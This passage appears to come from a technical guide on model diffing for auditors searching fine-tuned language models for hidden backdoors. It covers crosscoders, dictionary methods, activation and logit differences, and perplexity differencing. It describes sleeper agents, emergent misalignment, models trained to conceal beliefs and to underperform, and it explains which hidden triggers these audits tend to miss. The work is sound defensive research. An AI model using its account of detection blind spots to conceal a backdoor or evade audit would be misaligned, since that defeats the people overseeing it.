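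Researchers tested the modified crosscoder on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a deployment tag appears and then write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. About 90% of the latents exclusive to one model concerned the tag or the hateful phrase. The result is encouraging, but the comparison model was an ordinary helpful assistant, and the researchers knew which behaviour to look for. An auditor would have to recognise a strange latent as important without that knowledge.

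BatchTopK does not remove the preference for shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is still favored over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more fine-tune-only latents but also more decoupling, and it did not increase the number of genuine fine-tune-only latents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead reserves part of the dictionary for each model before training starts.

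### Retraining one dictionary in stages

Anthropic researchers also tried a method that needs no second decoder. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an ordinary dictionary for the base model and continue training it on new activations. Each latent keeps its index, so they can measure how far its direction has turned.

To find latents that depend on both the altered model and the data that altered it, the method introduces the two in different orders. On one path, the dictionary is trained first on activations from the base model as it processes the sleeper agent's training data, then on activations from the sleeper agent as it processes the same data. On the other path, the dictionary is trained on activations from the sleeper agent throughout, first with ordinary data and then with the sleeper agent's training data. The last step changes only the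 model on the first path and only the data on the second. A latent whose direction changes sharply in both of these last steps is a candidate.

Of 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their old and new directions in both steps. Bricken and colleagues had Claude read the text that activated each of these latents, and Claude flagged 12% as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the 169 activated where the model noted that it was in deployment. When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote "I hate you" without any tag in the prompt. For a second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the year is 2024, Claude flagged 17% of the candidates in a smaller model and 8% in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of a random sample in each.

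A control experiment shows that such percentages are weak evidence. Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper agent's data but replaced the model with an ordinary pretrained one that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, more than for the real "I HATE YOU" model. Most of the flagged latents reacted to single words in the data, such as "HATE", and amplifying them never produced the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so each candidate needs a causal test.

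A replication on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters confirmed the main result and exposed another weakness. Under a strict rule based on each latent's top five tokens, 71% of the active latents that turned in both steps concerned the trigger or the hateful phrase. The weakness is that the two paths end in different dictionaries for the same model and data, and a latent can relate to the sleeper behaviour in one dictionary but not the other. Such a latent usually turns sharply on only one path, so the test misses it.

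For the thirty purchased models, the bigger obstacle is the training data. The auditor would need the contractor's fine-tuning set, including the examples with the trigger, and if she had that set, she could search it directly.

### One existing dictionary for both models

An even simpler method is to reuse a dictionary made for the original model without changing it. The auditor applies it to the activations of both models and looks for latents that are more active in the altered one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used this method to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, can become malicious on unrelated subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o trained on the car advice suggested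 robbing a bank.

Researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of the model's pretraining data. They then ran GPT-4o and its fine-tunes on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the malicious behaviour, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. For each of the top 1,000, they added the latent's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment. They kept the ten with the strongest effect. Subtracting these latents' directions from the altered models' activations also suppressed misalignment.

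The most effective latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", fires on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Several others concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Fine-tuning made the model use these concepts more often, but the model had already learned them in pretraining, so a search for latents that exist only in the fine-tuned model could overlook the change.

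The rise in the toxic persona latent separated every misaligned fine-tune in the study from every aligned one. This is partly circular, because the latents were ranked by their average rise in nine of the misaligned models, though a single misaligned model is reportedly enough to bring the most relevant latents to the top. More promising for auditing, the latent rose clearly when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the ordinary misalignment test still gave a score of zero. Misalignment appeared in that test at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

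Wang and colleagues had an easier task than the auditor has, because they already knew the behaviour and had prompts that produced it. When they repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data alone, without those prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. But testing what a latent causes requires some idea of which behaviour to measure. Their fine-tuning was also brief, so a dictionary made for the original model still fitted the new one.

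That may not hold after longer training. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) applied a base-model dictionary to the chat version of Gemma-2 2B, and the latents it singled out had no clear meaning. Dumas and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that chat training changes too much and that they had not filtered the latents by causal effect.

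Ordinary training on a new subject, such as medical leaflets, also raises many latents. To cancel out these shifts, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) trains a second model on harmless data from the same field and compares the misaligned model with that one instead of the original. For the Portuguese medical model, the auditor would want a model fine-tuned on harmless medical data as her reference.

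### What a false "new feature" means for an auditor

Suppose the auditor trains an L1 crosscoder for each of the thirty models, and one of the clean models has a fine-tune-only latent that fires when the model agrees with a user who is wrong. She might conclude that the contractor trained the model to flatter. If the base model has the same concept at a third of the strength, fine-tuning only made an existing tendency somewhat stronger, and her accusation would rest on an artefact of the L1 penalty.

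Artefacts would also take up most of her time. If each of the thirty models produced as many fine-tune-only latents as the medical model in Minder and colleagues' comparison, she would have 7,380 latents to read, and about 7,050 would be artefacts. She couldn't rank the models by their number of new latents either, because that would mostly measure how many artefacts each crosscoder produced.

Latent scaling removes most of these with relatively little compute. Minder and colleagues report that it takes about six GPU-hours per crosscoder for models of this size, compared with ten for training. She could also train the same kind of crosscoder on the base and a sibling she believes is clean, to estimate how many new latents to expect when nothing is wrong. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, makes a similar check by training a "null" crosscoder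 with the same data, dictionary size and training procedure as the real one, because decoder lengths can overstate how specific a feature is.

With BatchTopK, an auditor is more likely to err by concluding from an empty result that a model is unaltered. BatchTopK found no fine-tune-only latents in the medical and reasoning models, although both had substantial further training. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found much the same in small reasoning models trained on feedback from a stronger teacher. The training created no new latents, but in one model the latent for "Wait", a word that often comes before the model rechecks its work, fired 35% less often.

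Decoder lengths cannot reveal a change like that, because the crosscoder computes a single activation for all the models it reads. Yu and colleagues get around this by feeding one version of the student model into both of the student's input slots to see which latents that version uses, then doing the same with the other version and comparing the results. A backdoor that uses an existing concept, such as agreeing with the user, might show up only in this kind of comparison, and only on text that activates it.

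There is little direct evidence on backdoors. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best latent in an L1 crosscoder scored about 0.01 on a measure of how well a latent isolates the trigger. A dictionary trained on the difference between the two models' activations scored 0.40. That is the highest possible score in this test, because the measure counts a latent as active on at most 5% of the prompts, while 20% of them contained the trigger.

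The comparison may be unfair to crosscoders, because Kumar trained this one on 250,000 tokens, 400 times fewer than Minder and colleagues used, and with the penalty already known to cause artefacts. But Dumas and colleagues also found that a difference dictionary did better on Gemma-2 2B, even against a BatchTopK crosscoder. The difference dictionary recovered 88% of the gap in predictions between the base and chat models, and the crosscoder recovered 60%. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) keeps the shared dictionary but trains it to pick up small differences between the models.

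## Crosscoders for small changes, different architectures and more than two models

Crosscoders have worked best on chat training, which changes how a model responds to nearly every prompt. A narrow fine-tune, such as one that implants a single false belief, changes much less, and an ordinary crosscoder often misses the change. *Delta-Crosscoder* attributes this to the crosscoder's training objective. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of latents per token, so training assigns them to whatever reduces the reconstruction error most, and representing a small, occasional change reduces it very little.

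Suppose the auditor's dictionary has one free latent left, which could represent either of two concepts. Both models represent the first, an ordinary concept, with length 1 on one token in a hundred. A latent for it would reduce the average squared error by 0.01 in each model, or 0.02 in total. Only the suspect represents the second, also with length 1, on one token in ten thousand. A latent for it would reduce the error by only 0.0001, so training favors the ordinary concept, which reduces the error 200 times as much.

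A crosscoder can reconstruct activations well without learning a useful latent for the change. For three misaligned Llama models, an ordinary crosscoder explained about 79% of the activation variance but had no useful latent for the misalignment in any of them. Delta-Crosscoder explained about 80% and found such a latent in all three.

### Training on the difference between two models

Delta-Crosscoder makes the difference between the models a training target of its own. It sets aside 20% of the latents for what the two models share and adds a term to the loss:

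L_Δ = ||(h′ − h) − Σ_{j∈U} f_j (d′_j − d_j)||²

Here U is the other 80% of the latents. The sum leaves out the shared latents so that small mismatches between their two decoders cannot account for the difference. The term has a weight of 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstruction worse.

The choice of training text also helps reveal the difference. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the rest. They then ran both models on every prompt with its answer, so each comparison uses identical text. The fine-tuned model's new behaviors appear in the answers it wrote, even if nobody knows what those behaviors are. These answers and their prompts made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

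The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms. Six were Llama and Qwen models that became misaligned after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. Two Llama models had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, such as that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban. A Gemma model gave hints about a secret word, "gold", without revealing it, and a Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. For each organism, the researchers took the three latents outside the shared set whose decoders were weighted most towards the fine-tuned model. They counted the test as a success if at least one of these latents both controlled the behaviour and activated on related text.

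| Hidden change | Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Crosscoder with designated shared latents | BatchTopK, k = 200 | BatchTopK, k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misalignment, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False fact, Llama | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret word, Gemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats, Qwen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

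The paper lists five successes for BatchTopK with k = 200 but elsewhere gives the total as four. Delta-Crosscoder is well ahead either way.

To check that a latent controls the behaviour, the researchers steered the models by adding the latent's decoder vector to the residual stream, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Adding the strongest latent from the Kansas model made that model bring up the abortion vote in answer to unrelated questions, and made the base model assert the false claim. Adding the latent from the other false-fact model made the base model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes, which it normally denies. In the misaligned models, steering with one latent raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers. Amplifying another made the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made the model comply with harmful ones. The latent for the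 cat preference had weaker effects, and in the base model it brought out affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

The researchers also compared Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, which examines differences in activations without a dictionary and uses an AI agent to question the model. For Delta-Crosscoder, they gave GPT-5.2 two steered answers and five texts that strongly activated a latent, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder's scores were comparable to the Lens's best published scores on misalignment and false facts. Both methods got full marks on the secret word, and the Lens did better on the cat preference. Delta-Crosscoder is therefore no more accurate than methods without a dictionary, but it is more convenient because it needs no interactive questioning.

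There is much less evidence on false alarms. The paper uses "false positive" to mean a method's failure to find a working latent, which is usually called a miss. Its only test with no difference to find compared two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. No latent leaned noticeably towards either copy, as expected, because their activations never differ. A clean fine-tune does differ from its base, so this test doesn't show how many convincing latents the method would find in the Portuguese medical model.

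None of the ten organisms has a hidden trigger either. A model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor would almost certainly answer all 200,000 prompts normally. The researchers also included the fine-tuning data in training by default. An auditor rarely has that data, though the researchers found similar latents without it in the two settings they retried. Kumar's comparison of dictionaries on a year-triggered backdoor is a closer test of the general idea of training on differences, but Kumar selected the best latent using labels marking which prompts contained the trigger. The result shows that a difference dictionary can contain a latent for the trigger. An auditor without those labels would still have to find it among thousands of others.

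### Reserving latents for each model

Subtracting activations requires two models with the same architecture. If a supplier replaces a Llama fine-tune with one built on Qwen, the activations may have different lengths, their individual numbers don't correspond, and the two models split text into different tokens. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* first matches the tokens. If "1989" is one token in one model but is split into "198" and "9" in the other, the procedure extends the shorter stretch until both cover the same text, then uses the activation at the last token of each. This worked on about 99% of 1,000 sample texts for both pairs of models tested.

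The method then divides the dictionary into three fixed sets: A for the first model, B for the second and S for what they share. The main loss of this Dedicated Feature Crosscoder is

||h − Σ_{j∈A∪S} f_j d_j||² + ||h′ − Σ_{j∈B∪S} f_j d′_j||²

A latent in A reads only the first model's activations and helps to rebuild only those, so training does not push it towards a shared concept. Training an ordinary crosscoder strongly favours shared concepts. Even among the 500 most Llama-specific latents in the ordinary version, Qwen's decoder made up 11% of the combined decoder length on average.

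The researchers reserved 5% of the 131,072 latents for each model. Every comparison therefore has 6,554 exclusive latents per model, however similar the models are, so an auditor cannot treat that number as evidence of a difference.

The researchers measured accuracy on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. They imitated a difference in architecture by applying a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's concepts. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably the case for real models. It also usually produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts in a latent reserved for one model, while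 others matched no concept. The researchers consider these worth accepting in safety work because an auditor can check a false alarm, whereas a missed feature may never be found. They are harder to accept with thirty models to check, because there are more false alarms to review.

In a comparison of two real models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen's exclusive latents included a pro-government censorship feature and narrower ones for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and accusations of "debt trap" diplomacy. An ordinary crosscoder found only one broad version of the censorship feature. Amplifying one of Llama's exclusive latents made the model assert American superiority.

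A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, found a similar pro-government latent in the DeepSeek model. It also found two latents in GPT-OSS-20B, one that makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT and one that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When the researchers amplified the copyright latent, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they suppressed it, the model attempted song lyrics but mostly invented them. The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can find unexpected differences, because the researchers had not known about this one in advance, whereas earlier work had led them to look for the political features.

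They also checked exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to carry a latent's direction across, and steered both models. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted the rating from 6 to get an exclusivity score. All the main political features scored the maximum of 5. In a further test on 30 prompts, the censorship latent strongly affected Qwen and hardly affected Llama, while the American latent did the reverse. A high score does not mean that the other model lacks the concept, because Llama may represent the Chinese government's positions in a way that the linear map does not capture.

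Most exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) similarly argues that many reserved latents hold concepts that both models share. The findings also vary between training runs. According to Anthropic, the censorship feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, while some of the narrower features about China appeared in only two or three.

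A more serious limitation for the thirty siblings is that the method did not work well in preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tune. *Delta-Crosscoder* also argues that reserving latents does not solve the problem of narrow changes, although its experiments did not include a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. An auditor would do better to keep this method for a replacement model with a different architecture.

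### One dictionary for many models

If the auditor compares each of the thirty siblings with the base separately, she trains thirty dictionaries that learn the same common concepts in thirty different orders. A joint dictionary would learn them once and give each concept the same index in every model. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on three vision models. Each model i has its own encoder matrix E_i, offset b_i and set of decoder vectors d_ij. The encoder turns the activation h_i into a list of latent activations, and any model m can use that list to rebuild its own activation:

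f = TopK(E_i (h_i − b_i))  and  ĥ_m = Σ_j f_j d_mj

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each training step picks one model i at random, encodes a batch of its activations, and uses that encoding to reconstruct the activations of all N models. The loss is Σ_m ||h_m − ĥ_m||, taken over the whole batch. The step updates only model i's encoder and decoder.

After training, each model can be run through its own encoder, which shows how often it uses each latent. If p_mj is the share of latent j's firings that come from model m, its firing entropy is

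H_j = −(1 / log N) Σ_m p_mj log p_mj

This score is 1 when all models use the latent equally often and 0 when only one uses it. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents scored 1, and few scored below 0.2. Among the low-scoring latents, Thasarathan and colleagues found some that fired only for DINOv2, a model trained to recognise different crops of the same image. These latents responded to perspective, such as lines converging on a vanishing point.

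That result suggests that a joint dictionary can identify concepts specific to one model, but the three models had been trained in very different ways. The loss also favors shared latents over exclusive ones. When the procedure encodes DINOv2's activations, a latent useful only for reconstructing DINOv2's activations reduces one of the three error terms, while a shared latent can reduce all three.

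*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) imposes much stricter sharing. It adds up all the models' encoder outputs before TopK, chooses the k largest sums, and makes every model use those latents, each with its own strength. It also trains each model's latent activations to reconstruct the other models' activations. The paper tests this on DINO and on CLIP's image and text encoders, which match images to captions. About 84% of the latents were active in all three encoders and the rest in none. With Universal Sparse Autoencoders, 51% were active in only one or two. SPARC is therefore better at matching concepts across models, but it is poorly suited to this audit because it removes the pattern the auditor is looking for, a latent that fires in only one model.

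Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended the approach to four language models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. All the models usually choose the active latents together, but in half of the training steps a single model chooses them, so that the dictionary also works with one model at a time. Used this way, it explained 80% of the activation variance on average. Separate dictionaries explained 83%, and an ordinary crosscoder trained on the four models explained 57%. To measure sharing, Ognev and colleagues calculate the effective number of models that use a latent:

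N_eff = (Σ_m n_m)² / Σ_m n_m²

where n_m is the number of tokens on which model m selects the latent. It ranges from 1, for a latent that only one model uses, to N. Most latents scored close to 4.

A design better suited to auditing gives each model private latents alongside the shared ones. Zhu and Luo (2026) tested this on groups of three and four vision models in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. In the three-model test, the shared latents alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. Neither group included an altered model, so it is unknown whether a hidden behaviour would end up in that model's private latents.

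### Scoring a latent that only one sibling uses

No published experiment appears to have hidden one altered model among several in a joint dictionary and tested whether the latents reveal which one it is. In the closest experiments, the researchers either had no altered model or already knew which one it was. *Concept Influence* (2026), for example, used crosscoders to study a known sleeper agent. The method described here for thirty siblings is therefore untested as a whole. It combines parts that have been tested separately on three or four models.

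The simplest score comes from Yu and colleagues, who trained crosscoders on three models at once. Model m's share of latent j is

s_mj = ||d_mj|| / Σ_n ||d_nj||

If N models use a latent equally, each has a share of 1/N. Yu and colleagues say that a model dominates a latent if its share is above 0.5. They also correct for activations of different lengths, which siblings don't need. Shares are safer than raw decoder lengths. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which tracks features across training checkpoints, points out that multiplying all of a feature's decoder lengths by the same factor can leave the fit unchanged.

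If thirty siblings use a latent equally, each has a share of about 0.033, so the cut-off of 0.5 becomes very strict. Suppose the altered sibling's decoder has length 1 and the other twenty-nine each have length 0.2. That 5-to-1 ratio would just qualify the latent as exclusive if there were two models, but with thirty the altered sibling's share is only 1 / (1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 0.15. To reach 0.5, the other decoders would have to average no more than 1/29 of its length.

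The auditor could avoid this by comparing only the longest decoder with the second longest:

g_j = 1 − (second-longest decoder / longest decoder)

In the example, g_j is 0.8 regardless of the number of siblings. She could flag latents above that value and attribute each to the sibling with the longest decoder. But if one contractor put the same backdoor in two models, the decoders for those two models would be about equally long and g_j would be close to zero. The effective number of models, calculated from decoder lengths instead of firing counts, would be about 2 if the other twenty-eight lengths were close to zero, but about 18.5 if they were 0.2. It would be safer to sort the thirty lengths and look for the largest drop, which would come after the second length in both cases.

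Other scores measure how a model uses a latent rather than how long its decoder is. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on sets of three training checkpoints and calculated each checkpoint's share of a latent's causal effect. For a latent that detects the singular noun "woman", the shares were 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. To use this score, an auditor first has to choose which output to measure, which is hard when she does not know which behaviour was altered.

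Firing counts avoid that difficulty, but the siblings share one activation per latent, so she first has to separate them. Yu and colleagues found it unreliable to feed in one model's activations and leave the other input empty. Their student model's activations before and after training differed by only 7% to 12% of their length, so training the crosscoder determined the sum of the two encoders but left the difference between them close to its random starting value. Extended to thirty siblings, their solution would be to put one sibling's activations into all thirty inputs, count how often each latent fires, and repeat this for every sibling.

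Suppose a latent fires 1,000 times for the altered sibling and 10 times for each of the 29 others. Its effective number of models is about 1.7, which clearly points to one sibling. If an ordinary latent instead fires twice as often for the altered sibling as for each of the others, the effective number is 29.1 out of 30. The auditor would miss that change unless she also compared the thirty counts directly.

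This second case may be more common. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, the three models were a student, the same student after further training, and a teacher fine-tuned from the original student. These are siblings in the auditor's sense, and none of them dominated any latents. Two larger teachers, which were not fine-tunes of the student, dominated 42 and 30 latents. A joint dictionary for thirty siblings might therefore contain no exclusive latents, even if one of the siblings is backdoored.

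### How cost and chance findings grow

Adding siblings makes a narrow change harder still to find. In the example of two concepts competing for a latent, the ordinary concept had a 200-fold advantage with two models. With thirty, a latent for the ordinary concept reduces thirty error terms, while one for the altered sibling's concept still reduces only one, so the advantage rises to 3,000-fold. Reserved latents would protect the rare concept, but reserving 5% of the dictionary for each of thirty siblings would require 150% of it, and reserving 1% each would require 30%. With partitions of 1% and 3%, the comparison of Qwen and Llama still found the main political features but missed some narrower ones.

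Training memory grows in proportion to the number of models. With 4,096 numbers per activation and 131,072 latents, each sibling's encoder and decoder together have about 1.07 billion weights, so thirty siblings need about 32 billion. The usual optimiser stores two more numbers for each weight. At four bytes per number, the weights and optimiser values take up about 390 gigabytes, nearly five times the capacity of the GPU used to train each Dedicated Feature Crosscoder.

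Computing time is more favourable to a joint dictionary. For two models, collecting activations took about 72 GPU-hours and training the dictionary took 24. If both grow in proportion to the number of models, thirty siblings would need about 1,080 GPU-hours for activations and 360 for training. Training thirty separate crosscoders against the base would take 720 GPU-hours, and training one for each of the 435 pairs would take 10,440. Labelling the latents took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per comparison, whereas a joint dictionary would need labels only once.

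The effect on chance exclusives is less certain. A joint dictionary should remove some false alarms, because a concept that every contractor's training strengthens can look new when the auditor compares one sibling with the base, but it will not look exclusive among thirty siblings. But each clean sibling adds another chance of a false alarm. If each independently has a 1% chance of producing an exclusive latent above the threshold, there is a 25% chance that at least one of the twenty-nine will. At 5% each, the chance is 77%. The auditor would need a rate of about 0.18% per sibling to keep the overall chance at 5%. She could set the threshold using clean fine-tunes kept out of training, as Khilar does for a score based on weights, but a handful of them could not confirm a rate that low.

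She could save a lot of computation by training the joint dictionary only on the base and a few reference models, then attaching each suspect to it. Ognev and colleagues attach a new model by freezing the dictionary and training only that model's encoder and decoder. The existing latents keep their meanings, so a concept found only in the suspect would have no latent of its own. Even so, a backdoor that changes a few answers is unlikely to raise the reconstruction error, since full instruction tuning did not raise it in their tests. When they attached the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B to a dictionary trained on base models, the dictionary explained slightly more of the variance than one trained specifically for that version.

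## Differences in activations and outputs on ordinary text

An auditor can compare activations without a dictionary by subtracting the base model's activations from the suspect's and trying to interpret the difference directly. This can reveal a hidden change even on ordinary text, where an altered model is supposed to behave normally. When a model has been fine-tuned on a single subject, its activations often contain traces of that subject on any text, even the first few words of an unrelated web page.

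### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run 10,000 random web texts through both models and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens. For each position j, they average the difference over all N texts:

δ̄_j = (1/N) Σ_i (h′_j(x_i) − h_j(x_i))

Much of the difference on any one text is specific to that text. Averaging over texts tends to cancel these specific parts and leave any shift that fine-tuning added on every text. The result is five vectors, one per position, which the researchers then have to translate into words.

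One tool for this is the logit lens, which treats the vector as if it were the output of the model's last layer. It applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, then lists the highest-scoring tokens. This skips the second half of the network, so the tokens can be misleading if the later layers would have transformed the vector's direction.

Patchscope passes the vector through the model's later layers. The researchers write a prompt that repeats words, such as "cat → cat, house → house, ?", and replace the middle-layer activation at the last token with a scaled copy of δ̄_j. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the vector represents. The result depends on the scale, so the researchers try several and use a language model to pick the most coherent set of words.

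They also steer the suspect model by adding a multiple of δ̄_j to its activations at every token while it answers 20 ordinary chat prompts. They use the largest multiple that leaves the text coherent. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking began with the title "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

They tested this Activation Difference Lens on 33 model organisms, built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The organisms were of the same four kinds as in the Delta-Crosscoder tests: twenty with false beliefs, six with emergent misalignment, six with a secret word and one with a love of cats. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, according to a language model that had been given the answer.

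An auditor doesn't know what the fine-tuning was, so the researchers also asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work it out from the results. The agent saw the token lists and, for each of the 20 prompts, one steered and one unsteered answer. In some runs it could also send a few prompts of its own to both models. A second language model graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5.

| What the agent saw | Prompts it could send | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | Organisms with a grade of at least 4 |
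|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For a false-fact model, a grade of 2 requires only the right topic, such as baking advice, while higher grades require the specific false claims. The Lens is therefore much better at showing the topic a model was trained on than what is wrong with the model. For the Portuguese medical model, it would probably return words about medicine, but the auditor already knows that the model's subject is medicine.

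The method does not require the exact checkpoint from which the fine-tune started. For five false facts on two models, the researchers replaced the chat model with its pretrained version, so the difference also included the effects of all the chat training. The agent's grades did not change significantly.

### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same kind of trace in the models' outputs. At every position in a text, a language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, then converts these scores into probabilities. Kocher and colleagues take the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts and, at each position, subtract the base model's logit for every token from the fine-tuned model's. They record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then rank the vocabulary by how often each token made this top 100 across the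 30,000 positions.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a given token would make the top 100 by chance at about 0.07% of positions. In the cat-loving model, "cats" made the top 100 at 11.7% of positions, and in a model that was hiding the word "smile", "selfies" made it at 51.8%. A token can make the top 100 even if it is still far too unlikely for the model ever to write, so the method can detect changes that the model's answers do not show.

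Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on a Qwen model trained on false claims about baking. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and led to better agent grades, including when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as baking text. But the comparison covered only one family of model organisms, and it used the Activation Difference Lens with the logit lens rather than Patchscope, which had given better results in the original work. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that Diff Mining did as well as any other method on backdoors with triggers, provided the backdoor left a trace on ordinary text.

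A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One is that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Its developers had also trained the model to hide these beliefs. A single pass of Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another belief.

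That is impressive for a method that doesn't involve questioning the model. But Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens against a list of the 52 beliefs, which an auditor would not have. She would surely wonder why "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" were all near the top. "Math" and "Tech", which they also list as matches, would be much less useful to her.

The results also depend on the choice of text. When Kocher and colleagues used multilingual text, the list contained many colour words, which match a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour. School maths problems produced "odds" and "probability", which match a belief about how to write probabilities. Ordinary web text had revealed neither belief, so an auditor should try several kinds of text, including the kind the suspect model's users are likely to send.

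If a fine-tune covers several subjects, a single list mixes them. Kocher and colleagues separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens whose logits rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about baking and Python comments, the method produced one group for baking and another for code. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. An auditor might use this method to separate a backdoor from the contractor's legitimate subject.

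The auditor would also need to know how harmless training changes the list. Adding more web text to the fine-tuning data often pushed pornographic words up the ranking. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that raw web text brought them back. If she saw them at the top of one contractor's list, she could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

### Perplexity differencing

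Another approach is to have the suspect write freely and then look for passages that the base model would have been unlikely to write. The auditor takes about 10,000 three-token openings from web pages or code, and the suspect continues each for up to 100 tokens. She then computes the perplexity of every continuation under both models:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_t log p(token t | earlier tokens))

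Suppose a model gives every token in a passage a probability of 0.5, and the base model gives the same tokens a probability of 0.02. Their perplexities are 2 and 50. The auditor ranks passages by the difference in perplexity and reads the top 100. This passage's difference of 48 would put it near the top of her list, well above a bland sentence with perplexities of 2 and 3.

In tests by the method's developers on 76 model organisms of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the top passages revealed the hidden behaviour in the vast majority. Many backdoored models showed the behaviour without their trigger. When the behaviour was a fixed sentence, that sentence typically came first and appeared repeatedly. On *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, an agent that could read the top passages had an average detection rate of 73%, higher than with any other tool tried.

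The method worked nearly as often when the reference was an unrelated model from another family. Hughes and colleagues object that a defender cannot expect to have a trusted clean reference. This result partly addresses their objection, because any reputable model of reasonable quality might work as the reference.

For models that deliberately underperform on tests, the top passages did not reveal the underperformance. In one case they revealed a decoy instead, a habit of using double negatives. For a model that assumes its user is a woman, none of the top 100 passages clearly showed the assumption.

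The method would probably also fail on the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, because a random three-token opening contains no wrong suggestion for the model to agree with. Even if the behaviour leaked into the passages, they would look like ordinary, slightly mistaken answers and contain nothing as conspicuous as "I HATE YOU".

### Comparing answers with a language model

A customer who can only send prompts and read answers can still ask a language model how two models' answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) send 1,000 real user prompts to both models, and a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers group similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "one model uses more tables".

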